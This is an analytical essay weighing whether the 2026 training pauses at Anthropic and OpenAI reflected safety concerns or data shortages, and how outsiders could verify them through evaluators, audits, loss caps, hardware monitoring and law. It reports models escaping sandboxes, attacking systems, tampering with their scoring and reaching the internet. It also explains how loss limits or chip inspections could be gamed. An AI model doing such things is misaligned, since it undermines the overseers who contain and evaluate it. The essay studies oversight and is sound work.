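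The charge about self-improving AI has good support in Anthropic's own prospectus, if Mowshowitz has read it correctly. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it announced the change publicly, so the claim that it did so "quietly" is wrong.

Amodei's essays contain a reply to the main charge, though he may not have intended one. In September he argued that if careful companies did not build AI, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would get it instead. On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, he added that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This supports building AI carefully, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to build it first.

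## Which observations separate the explanations

Anthropic said it delayed pretraining in November "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A company would give this reason whether it had stopped for safety or wanted to hide a shortage of good text, so the statement hardly helps an outsider choose between the two explanations.

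An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely when that explanation is true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. If 90% of companies that stop for safety would announce a safety reason, and 90% of companies hiding a data shortage would too, the ratio is 1 and the announcement favours neither explanation. If 60% of companies that stop for safety would take some other step, but only 15% of those hiding a shortage would, the ratio is 4, and seeing that step quadruples the odds that safety was the reason.

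In the table, "safety" means the company would have stopped even with plenty of good new data, and "data shortage" means it would have gone ahead if it had had the data.

| What to observe | Expected if safety was the reason | Expected if data was short |
|---|---|---|
| Stage stopped | Work in which a model can act, such as RL and hacking tests; pretraining if the worry is theft or a much stronger model | Pretraining if text is short; the largest RL runs if tasks are short |
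| Timing | Soon after an incident or an alarming test | When a large run is due to start |
| Pretraining loss beforehand | No particular pattern | Smaller falls for each increase in compute |
| Idle chips and reassigned staff | Security, monitoring and alignment experiments | Writing synthetic text, testing repetition, cleaning data |
| Spending on data licences and task-writing | No jump | A jump before or during the stop |
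| Real condition for restarting | A repair or a safety test | A new dataset, whatever the company announces |
| Rivals with similar data | Slow down only after similar incidents or by agreement | Slow down at about the same time |
| The next model | As good for its compute as earlier models | Worse for its compute, or larger and costlier to run |

The timing of a pause can be strong evidence of its cause. A lab that pauses for safety will usually do so just after an incident. If a data shortage instead forced a pause in a random week, and the lab had serious incidents in three weeks of the year, the pause would fall in one of those weeks only about 6% of the time. A lab short of data could wait for an incident to use as cover, but that incident might not justify pausing the stage of training that was short of data.

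The table compares only concern for safety and a data shortage as explanations for a pause. Evidence against a data shortage may fit an ordinary repair, a lack of chips or a political motive just as well as it fits concern for safety.

### What outsiders can already see

#### Purchases of text

Labs running out of text should be buying more of it for training. Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, had logged 99 of them by September 2026. In an interview for The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he explained that training is becoming less common in these deals because chatbots now summarise publishers' articles in their answers, and some publishers charge for that. A text shortage should produce the opposite trend, although a lab could also buy text without telling anyone.

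One deal looks more suspicious. In early November, Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press. Its next pretraining run was due to start that month. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that the company had long relied on fair use, an exception in American copyright law, while its rivals paid.

The known terms, however, have little to do with training, and Anthropic was apparently buying current information for Claude's answers. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), which relayed a report by Adweek, the deal allowed Claude to show the agency's live results on the night of the US midterm elections. The two sides did not disclose the deal's price or duration. Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate, and without their latest articles Claude struggled to answer questions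 about current events.

The blocking could also have left Anthropic with less text than OpenAI, which has agreements with more than ten media organisations, though news makes up a tiny part of a modern training set. An agency that publishes 2,000 stories a day, averaging 700 words each, would produce about 34 billion tokens in fifty years, less than 0.1% of a 41-trillion-token training run. No plausible number of newspaper deals would fix a serious shortage, so a lab that had one would probably spend its money elsewhere.

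Publishers' deals also have causes other than a need for text. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta signed a multi-year licence with the magazine publisher, but Meta's purchases are not evidence of why OpenAI or Anthropic stopped training. Overall, the 2026 deals are slight evidence against a text shortage. Spending on code, expert writing and reinforcement learning tasks would be better evidence, but the labs don't publish those figures.

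#### Staff

Staff moves are better evidence. A lab short of text needs its pretraining researchers more than usual, because they can improve the filtering of web text, test how many times text can usefully be repeated, and generate substitutes for it. Yet Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The dozens who moved in earlier months did so "for the indefinite future".

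A text shortage might explain some of the moves from pretraining, since staff there have less to do when a run is postponed and can be lent to the security team with little disruption. It would not explain moves from the RL and inference teams, which would be as busy as ever. The earlier moves were also indefinite, which is hard to explain if the aim was to occupy people until January.

Anthropic's reassignments in the spring are weaker evidence. The company reported that most of the teams it redirected in April had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, but nobody outside it knows how many of those people came from pretraining. Hiring figures would be the more direct test, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many people it hired in 2026 to prepare text or write tasks.

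#### Chips

Less is known about the chips. In his essay, as quoted by Rojas, Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Both explanations predict this, so telling them apart requires knowing what the research is for.

How a lab uses its chips during a pause matters because generating text for six weeks might relieve a data shortage, while simply waiting would not. At the rate OpenAI's models reportedly produced words in 2024, a lab could generate about 5.6 trillion tokens in six weeks, or 14% of a 41-trillion-token training set, although it would have to select carefully. If Anthropic's records showed that it used a large block of chips to generate training text from November to January, the data-shortage explanation would become much more likely. If they showed that the chips were used mostly for serving customers,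 security tests and alignment experiments, it would become somewhat less likely.

#### Rivals

In August, all the frontier AI labs seemed to be slowing down. Siegler wrote that "we're sort of paused" and compared this to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. A data shortage could explain a shared slowdown, since labs that draw on the same web might run short of text together.

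Companies might also stop at the same time because they learned of the same danger. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own incidents in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's incident therefore contributed to both companies' stops, so their timing is only weak evidence of a shared data shortage.

The rivals' behaviour in November is somewhat more useful. If every lab had run out of new web data by then, Anthropic would probably not have been the only one to postpone a run. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept up frequent model updates. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although they also wanted limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. But the models that rivals release in November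 finished pretraining months earlier, so a data shortage would affect releases only later. A lab whose next run was not due until spring would also have nothing to postpone yet.

### Costly signals

In economics, a costly signal, unlike cheap talk, is an action that reveals a motive because it would not benefit an actor who lacked that motive. A pause seems to qualify when further training would have been profitable, since a company that cared only about profit would have continued. If the next model was going to disappoint anyway, the company gives up much less by pausing, so the pause is weaker evidence of concern for safety.

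Three imaginary labs could each delay pretraining by six weeks. Any lab that delays gains 1 arbitrary unit of reputation.

| Lab | Reputation | Value it puts on the added safety | Cost of waiting | Net result of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, with plenty of text | 1 | 4 | 3 | +2 |
| Unconcerned, with plenty of text | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Unconcerned, short of text | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

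If a lab delays training, outsiders can rule out that it has plenty of training text and no concern about safety. They still can't tell whether it is concerned about safety or unconcerned but short of text, because a lab in either position benefits from delaying. To find out, they have to look for an action that requires a lab to give up at least as much when it is short of text as when it has plenty.

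Moving researchers out of pretraining and RL is such an action. If it lowers each lab's payoff by another 1, the concerned lab still has a payoff of +1, even if the transfers add nothing to safety. The lab that is short of text falls to −0.5, so it won't move its researchers. It would actually lose more, because it would give up the people who could find substitutes for text.

Some of Anthropic's other steps in November have the same property. It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which reduces sales whether or not it is short of text. Rojas adds that Anthropic limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing. The 14-day wait also keeps each new model away from capabilities research. A lab short of text would especially want to use its best new model for that research, because a strong model can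 write training text and help invent methods that need less of it.

Pausing RL training is a bigger sacrifice than pausing a test, because it delays the model itself rather than some knowledge about it. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong post on the summer's events, describes the pause in hacking tests as relatively minor and the one in higher-risk RL environments as plausibly "a lot more expensive". The post also includes a guess that Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released around the same time, had finished training well before.

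A costly signal can become unreliable if the reward for sending it grows. Nolan observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety than each other without slowing so much that they lost customers. If the reputation gained in the example were worth 2 instead of 1, the lab short of text would still gain 0.5 after moving its researchers, so the transfers would no longer reveal its shortage. In November, Anthropic was also asking Congress for a law based on its own practices, so it had more to gain than usual from looking restrained.

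The other is compulsion, because a company's action reveals little about its values if it had no real choice. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that events sometimes compel it to act in ways that are not obvious. OpenAI's August stop on Astra was partly compelled, since OpenAI's own framework required safeguards that the company did not yet have.

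#### Could a lab fake a pause without anyone telling?

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay, Jacob Young argued that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover while racing ahead. Afterimage thought that a mostly fake pause would sacrifice trust in the company for very minor gains, at least until superintelligence was only months away.

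These are good reasons to believe that the November run did not start, but weaker reasons to believe the stated motive. A company that delayed because of its text supply and then did useful security work would not have to lie to its staff, and an employee might see nothing to report. Only the few people who had read both the data team's forecast and the board papers would know whether security or the text supply had decided the matter.

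### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule combines separate pieces of evidence. The odds of two explanations, after seeing the evidence, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each observation:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Suppose a lab does roughly what Anthropic did in November, and that safety and a text shortage are equally likely explanations at the start. The probabilities in the table are invented to show the method, and nobody has measured them.

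| Observation | Chance if safety | Chance if text shortage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delays pretraining with no incident | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Its loss had been falling | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| It moves over 100 staff to safety and security | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| It ties the restart to progress on safety | 90% | 30% | 3 |

The first observation favours a shortage by four to one. The second favours safety, but only slightly, because a shortage slows the fall in loss only gradually. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of safety, a probability of about 82%.

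#### When one observation repeats another

That calculation wrongly treats the staff moves and the restart condition as independent. The same managers approved both as parts of one plan, so a lab that moves 100 people to security to look careful will almost certainly also announce a restart condition that sounds careful.

Suppose that only 30% of all labs short of text would state a safety condition for restarting, but that 75% of those that had already moved their staff would do so. Once an observer has counted the staff moves, the stated condition multiplies the odds that the pause is for safety by 90/75, or 1.2, instead of 90/30, or 3. The overall odds fall to 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%.

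Press reports that share a source are easy to mistake for independent evidence. Ten articles about the November delay may each mention the security work, the transfers and the conditions for restarting, but they all rely on one essay by Amodei. They count as one source, which is good evidence of what Anthropic decided to disclose.

#### When a signal is cheap

Any lab can easily state a restart condition. If every lab hiding a shortage would do so as readily as a sincere one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the condition isn't evidence for either explanation. Without it, the odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

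Staff moves would be weaker evidence if they were also easy to fake. The lab might count people who would have changed jobs anyway, or plan to move them back quietly in January. If 40% of labs short of text would make such moves, the ratio for staff moves would fall from 4 to 1.5.

| Assumption | Odds of safety to shortage | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| All four observations are independent | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
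| The restart condition partly repeats the staff moves | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Any lab would state such a condition | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The staff moves are also easy to fake | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

The same facts can therefore support either conclusion. Which one they support depends mainly on how hard it would be for a lab short of text to give up those 100 people. Arguing about that is more useful than arguing further about whether Amodei sounds sincere.

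The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. On the third row's assumptions, someone who began by giving the safety explanation a 20% chance would end at 27%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 86%. This evidence is too weak to bring them close to agreement. That would take an observation with a likelihood ratio of 20 or 50, most likely from the companies' internal records.

### The three stops that followed incidents

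A shortage of text is a poor explanation for OpenAI's pauses in July and August. They mostly affected jobs in which models could take actions, rather than pretraining, which is the stage that uses up text. The first pause also came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in.

A shortage of RL tasks fits somewhat better, since two weeks without RL would give engineers some time to write and repair tasks. But OpenAI also stopped inference and evaluations, which don't use up training tasks, and it restarted jobs one at a time as each met the new security standard. Safety is therefore a much more likely explanation for the halts as a whole, whether the company was concerned about the public or its own liability.

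The hold on OpenAI's largest planned RL run should be judged separately, because a shortage of tasks would explain it just as well as safety concerns would. OpenAI said it was waiting for evidence of alignment, but it could easily have said so in either case. The hold is weak evidence for either explanation until we know which tasks were planned for the run in August and whether the run that eventually started used substantially more or different ones.

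#### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's pause is the clearest case of the four. Anthropic used risk to decide which environments to switch off and which to reopen, whereas a lab short of tasks would have tried to keep them all running. It also changed its new monitoring so that training would not teach the model to evade it, which a company looking for an excuse would have had little reason to do.

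Anthropic also had experimental reasons to worry about what models learn in RL. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack systems belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders, and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

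The experiment doesn't justify every part of the pause. An environment can be risky because it gives a model a network to explore, even if its scoring is sound, and Anthropic has not said how many of the environments with this risk also had flawed scoring. But the experiment does show that a developer could have a strong reason to remove working environments from training even if it isn't short of them and removing them slows the model's progress. Safety or ordinary repair explains the pause well, but a data shortage hardly explains it.

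#### OpenAI's September pause

The September halt began when a model in training reached the internet, and OpenAI resumed after closing the gap that allowed this and retesting the containment. It is unclear whether pretraining stopped, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. Even if pretraining did stop, eleven days would have been too short to relieve a shortage of text, and a company that wanted time to generate more would be unlikely to choose a halt that might also stop it from running its strongest models with tools.

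Safety, or ordinary repair, explains OpenAI's pause much better than a data shortage does. If the pause was meant to hide a shortage, an incident happened to occur just as the shortage began to affect training, and OpenAI then ended the pause within two weeks, when the shortage presumably remained. The incident doesn't prove the motive, because a company could exaggerate one.

### The November delay

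The two observations that most clearly separate the explanations in the other cases both favour a data shortage in this one. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the stage that needs text, and no incident came first. The timing would also have suited a lab that was short of data. According to Rojas, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after Opus 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October. When a lab has just finished a series of models, its data team would be working out what to train the next one on.

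Several other observations favour the safety explanation. Anthropic's pretraining loss had been falling, its known licensing deal was for election results, and its rivals did not visibly stop. Most importantly, Anthropic moved people away from the teams that would have to solve a text shortage. The delay also has a security purpose specific to pretraining, because the risk of theft starts when the first copy of a model is saved. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

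Safety is a somewhat more likely explanation than a shortage of text, but the two would be about equally likely if the staff moves turned out to be small or temporary. No public evidence points specifically to a shortage at Anthropic. The case for one rests on the stage and timing of the pause, which would look the same if the company was afraid that someone would steal its next model.

An ordinary gap in the schedule is harder to dismiss. Anthropic may have needed the chips for the later training of models it had already pretrained, and November may never have been a firm start date. This would explain the stage, the timing, the falling loss and the continuing research without a shortage of data. It explains the staff moves less well, but Anthropic could have made those for safety and still lost very little time. An internal plan from September or October with a November start date and chips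 reserved for it would be good evidence that the company gave something up by pausing.

Politics could have influenced the length of the delay. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post noticed that the delay ends at about the time the new Congress is seated, and was "slightly more scared that this is a fake out". The timing is weak evidence, since January is also the natural month to reschedule anything postponed in November.

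### What January and the next model could show

Starting training in January would be weak evidence for any explanation of the pause. A company would start then if it had finished its security work, finished assembling its training text, or always intended to wait until the new year.

Outsiders would learn more from an extension, which Amodei has left open, especially if Anthropic attributed it to a particular measure that was not ready, such as one of the restricted clusters. Each additional month hurts a lab with plenty of text more than the last, because its rivals keep advancing. If the extension ran well into spring while OpenAI and Google trained new base models, Anthropic would be accepting a competitive loss that few companies would accept for appearances. A lab still short of text might also extend the delay, but it would then want its pretraining researchers back.

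Outsiders can use job titles, publications and team announcements to tell roughly whether the 100 researchers are still working on security by the middle of 2027. If they quietly returned to pretraining in January, that would suggest the lab had given up little by moving them. Large new contracts for code, expert writing or specialised archives in the same months would also be some evidence of a data shortage, although a growing lab buys more data in any case.

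If several labs postponed pretraining runs at once without a safety incident, a shared data shortage would become more plausible, unless the labs had agreed to slow down together or a new law had required it. If OpenAI starts a much larger run in early 2027 and its loss keeps falling, it will be harder to believe that Anthropic stopped because it had run out of public web data, since both companies have access to nearly all of it.

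Anthropic's next model will provide the most direct evidence, but only if the company publishes the model's loss against compute on both recent prose and code. Even then, a recent data shortage might raise the loss by less than the margin of error of most scaling formulas. A higher price per token might be an earlier sign, because a lab short of text would have to build larger models that cost more to run, but companies also raise prices for other reasons.

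The most telling comparison would be between the training data planned for a November start and the data used in January. If the two are nearly the same, Anthropic was not waiting for data. A good model would not rule out a shortage, because Anthropic could have been short of text in November and used the delay to generate 5 trillion excellent tokens.

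## How outsiders could check

Anthropic's plan for a November run and its data team's forecasts are on the company's computers. Outsiders could get such evidence by working inside the company, auditing it, measuring its models or chips, or relying on employees and courts.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

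An evaluator trying to learn why a run was late would start with documents written before the public announcement. The most useful would be the original schedule, the data team's estimate of how much new text would help, and the messages in which managers decided to wait. If the data team was optimistic and the security team had asked for more time, the safety explanation would be much more likely.

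METR's list of publications from September to early November includes reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, but no check of whether either company paused as it said.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 but thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it made the margin look larger than Anthropic believed it was. A public account of a pause could differ from the internal one in the same way, and an outside reviewer with access to both could find the difference.

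METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in those categories. Its redaction rights were broader for METR's November assessment, when it could remove anything non-public. METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

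These terms matter for a pause because Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. METR might therefore be able to publish its conclusion about a delay but not the schedule or data forecast behind it. Readers would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that may be ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations.

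OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

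Motives would be especially hard for Apollo to report because its terms bar it from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI delayed its largest RL run in August because it had too few good tasks. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need a document showing it. Apollo could at least tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

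EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Other researchers warned that the limits could prevent a definite finding.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is the arrangement most relevant to the pauses. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, using saved copies of the model and records of its attempts. Those records presumably carry dates, so if this is the run that OpenAI put on hold in August, METR should be able to see how long the hold lasted, although its task is to study the model's behaviour, not the schedule.

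#### Independence and checkable claims

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR staff. Independence is also a concern with Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

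METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that friendships haven't silenced it. Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" is premature because companies seldom make standardised safety claims that anyone could prove false. This is a serious problem for a company's conditions for restarting training, such as "better alignment", but less so for the pause itself, because whether a training run started on a given date is a yes-or-no question.

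Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Anthropic could claim, for example, that its September plan included a pretraining run in November, that it had reserved chips for the run, and that the planned training text was ready. METR could confirm or reject each claim without revealing how much text Anthropic has.

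Embedded evaluators are well placed to confirm that a pause happened, and better placed than any other outsider to investigate why. They can't make a pause last, but they could report that it had ended early if the company still gave them access.

### The White House Accord

In September, Anthropic and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House added deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

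An internal control is a procedure that prevents or catches mistakes and misconduct, such as a bank's rule that two people must approve any large transfer. An AI company might require its security team to sign off before a halted training job restarts, and an auditor could pick thirty restarted jobs at random and ask to see the signatures. OpenAI's August measures would suit this kind of audit, since the company said it restarted jobs only as they met its new security standard.

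The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is awkward. But an auditor who started at Anthropic in December would arrive during the pretraining delay and could watch managers make the decision to restart. Minutes and emails are also easier to interpret while the people who wrote them still remember the arguments.

A company might also satisfy the Accord without letting an auditor examine a pause. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but none of the four is assigned to check why OpenAI stopped training.

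Audits of this kind could confirm that a company followed its own procedure for stopping and restarting. Auditors would learn little about the motive, because the security team's signature would be the same whether or not the data team welcomed the extra time. Audits could make a pause somewhat more likely to last, since managers who wanted to restart early would have to override a written rule that an auditor would check. But no law prevents a company from rewriting the rule or leaving the Accord.

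### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve partly to propose a shared limit. Developers would agree not to train a base model below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). An evaluator would check compliance by measuring the loss of each new base model.

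Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as the limit. As oaoage summarises them, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL, a lab can shift its loss by changing its training or test format, and a limit would push labs towards more RL, which could be more dangerous.

Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models show how RL could raise capability without breaking a limit on loss. Suppose the labs had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.90 on OpenAI's code. GPT-4o, with a loss of about 0.904 and a score of 127 on Anthropic's capability index, would have complied. So would o1, which had the same loss but scored 142.5 after more RL, and o3, which had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, 22 points more than GPT-4o. The limit would have ruled out only GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876 but scored 137, lower than both o1 and o3.

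Ivanov concludes from his study of open-weight models that capping loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his results also hold for the leading labs. That would still be a large reduction. But a cap also encourages RL, the training stage in which models have learned to cheat on their scoring.

#### How a lab could game the number

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter "Z" could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter.

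A lab could also raise a model's measured loss by a small amount, which would be harder to notice than an infinite loss. Suppose the agreed minimum loss is 0.76 and a model's true loss is 0.70. If its developer trained it to assign one token in every hundred a probability about 22,000 times too low, the loss on those tokens would rise by 10 and the average loss by 0.10. The model would then measure 0.80 and appear to comply. A little further training could restore its real ability.

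Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training methods and datasets, and possibly train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Reading the datasets would also be a good way to look for a data shortage, because auditors would learn how much text the lab has and how often the lab repeats it.

Nobody has yet appointed an outsider to check. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on limits name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan suggests embedded evaluators. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so a limit of 0.76 would mean something different at each. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The evaluators would probably have to run it inside each lab and keep its text secret, because otherwise the text could end up in the next model's training data.

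#### What accepting a limit would reveal

A lab that had run out of training text could accept a loss limit and give up almost nothing, since it would struggle to cross the limit anyway. Agreeing to a limit is therefore weak evidence that the lab cares about safety, as is delaying a run.

A limit could make a pause more durable by replacing a company's own judgement with a number that others can check. But researchers would keep finding better training methods that the company wasn't allowed to use. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, six months under a limit would leave an unused improvement of about 0.08, equal to the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The longer the limit held, the more a company would gain by breaking it. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, but would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining.

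### Watching chips and electricity

Outsiders can observe some of a data centre's activity without the owner's help. If 100,000 chips each draw about a kilowatt at full load, idling half of them would cut demand by tens of megawatts. The electricity supplier would see the drop on its meter, and a satellite might detect less heat from the cooling equipment.

The readings would not show why the chips were idle, because power use would fall the same way whether the company was rebuilding its sandboxes, waiting for training text or repairing a broken cooling system.

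Heavy chip use doesn't disprove a pause, because a company that has genuinely halted pretraining can use the same chips to serve customers, test safeguards or run small experiments. It can also use them to generate synthetic text, so a lab that was short of data might use as much electricity during a pause as before it.

The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips calculate at once and then wait while they exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern because requests arrive at different times. An observer with power readings taken several times a second might be able to distinguish training from serving.

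But operators have an innocent reason to smooth out these swings in power use, which can damage the grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes ways to do this, including having chips run meaningless calculations during quiet moments. A company that did this to protect the grid would also make its training harder to detect.

#### Records kept by the chips

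Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the starting point for most research on verifying large training runs. Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they hold, while the developer keeps a record of the run's data, code and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the recorded run could have produced those weights. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

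Inspectors could detect a hidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips claims to have stopped pretraining but secretly uses 5,000 of them for a run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of not being involved, so inspectors who check 60 chips have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing the run. A smaller run would be harder to catch but also less useful. Even 5,000 chips, at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, would complete only about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in six weeks, less than a twentieth of a run of 5 × 10²⁶.

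Sampling fails if the lab rents chips that the inspectors don't know about or alters the software that records the fingerprints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, to reduce reliance on any one method. They include security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or still need serious testing, so they could not have verified any of the 2026 pauses.

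Proposals for pacing in 2026 have made the problem harder. Larsen and colleagues, for example, discuss having companies move compute from capabilities research to other work. To verify that, inspectors would have to know what each job was for, but a chip running a safety experiment can look much like one running capabilities research.

Hardware checks work best for establishing whether a pause happened and is still in force. That makes them valuable for agreements between rivals, who mainly need to know quickly if somebody has restarted. Inspectors can learn little about motive from them unless they can also read the training data. Shavit's records would show which text a lab used in January but not which text it had planned to use in November.

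### Employees and shareholders

An employee who knows that a safety pause was really about data could tell the authorities. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. A data shortage isn't such a danger, but an invented safety pause might breach the act, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

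SB 53 may not protect the people who prepare training data, who are the most likely to know about a shortage. They could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Neither law is much help to someone who goes to a journalist instead. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in August. The act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

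Anthropic has had more to fear from its shareholders since it became a listed company on 19 November. American securities law prohibits misleading investors about anything important to the value of their shares. A shortage of training text would probably count, because it could hold back every later model, while six weeks of security work delays only one. If the truth came out and the share price fell, people who had bought shares after the misleading statement could sue. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall is $15 billion, and damages equal to even a small part of that would far exceed California's penalty.

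#### Why a lawsuit might not reveal the motive

The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that the main anti-fraud rule prohibits half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave something out, but not pure silence. Anthropic might not have to tell investors that it was low on text, but it would take a risk if it said a delay was for safety and left out a shortage that had mattered more.

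Mixed motives are harder to punish. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about what directors had told shareholders before a merger, the Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for misstating their reasons, but that a hidden motive isn't enough if what they said about the subject itself was true. A company that was short of text but also needed better security, and used the pause to build it, might therefore avoid liability even if the shortage was the deciding reason for the pause.

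Shareholders also usually have to present specific evidence of deceit before a court will let them demand internal documents. The evidence they need is in those documents, so they often depend on an insider to get started. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, can demand documents itself. It also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those exceed $1 million, which gives employees a reason to come forward.

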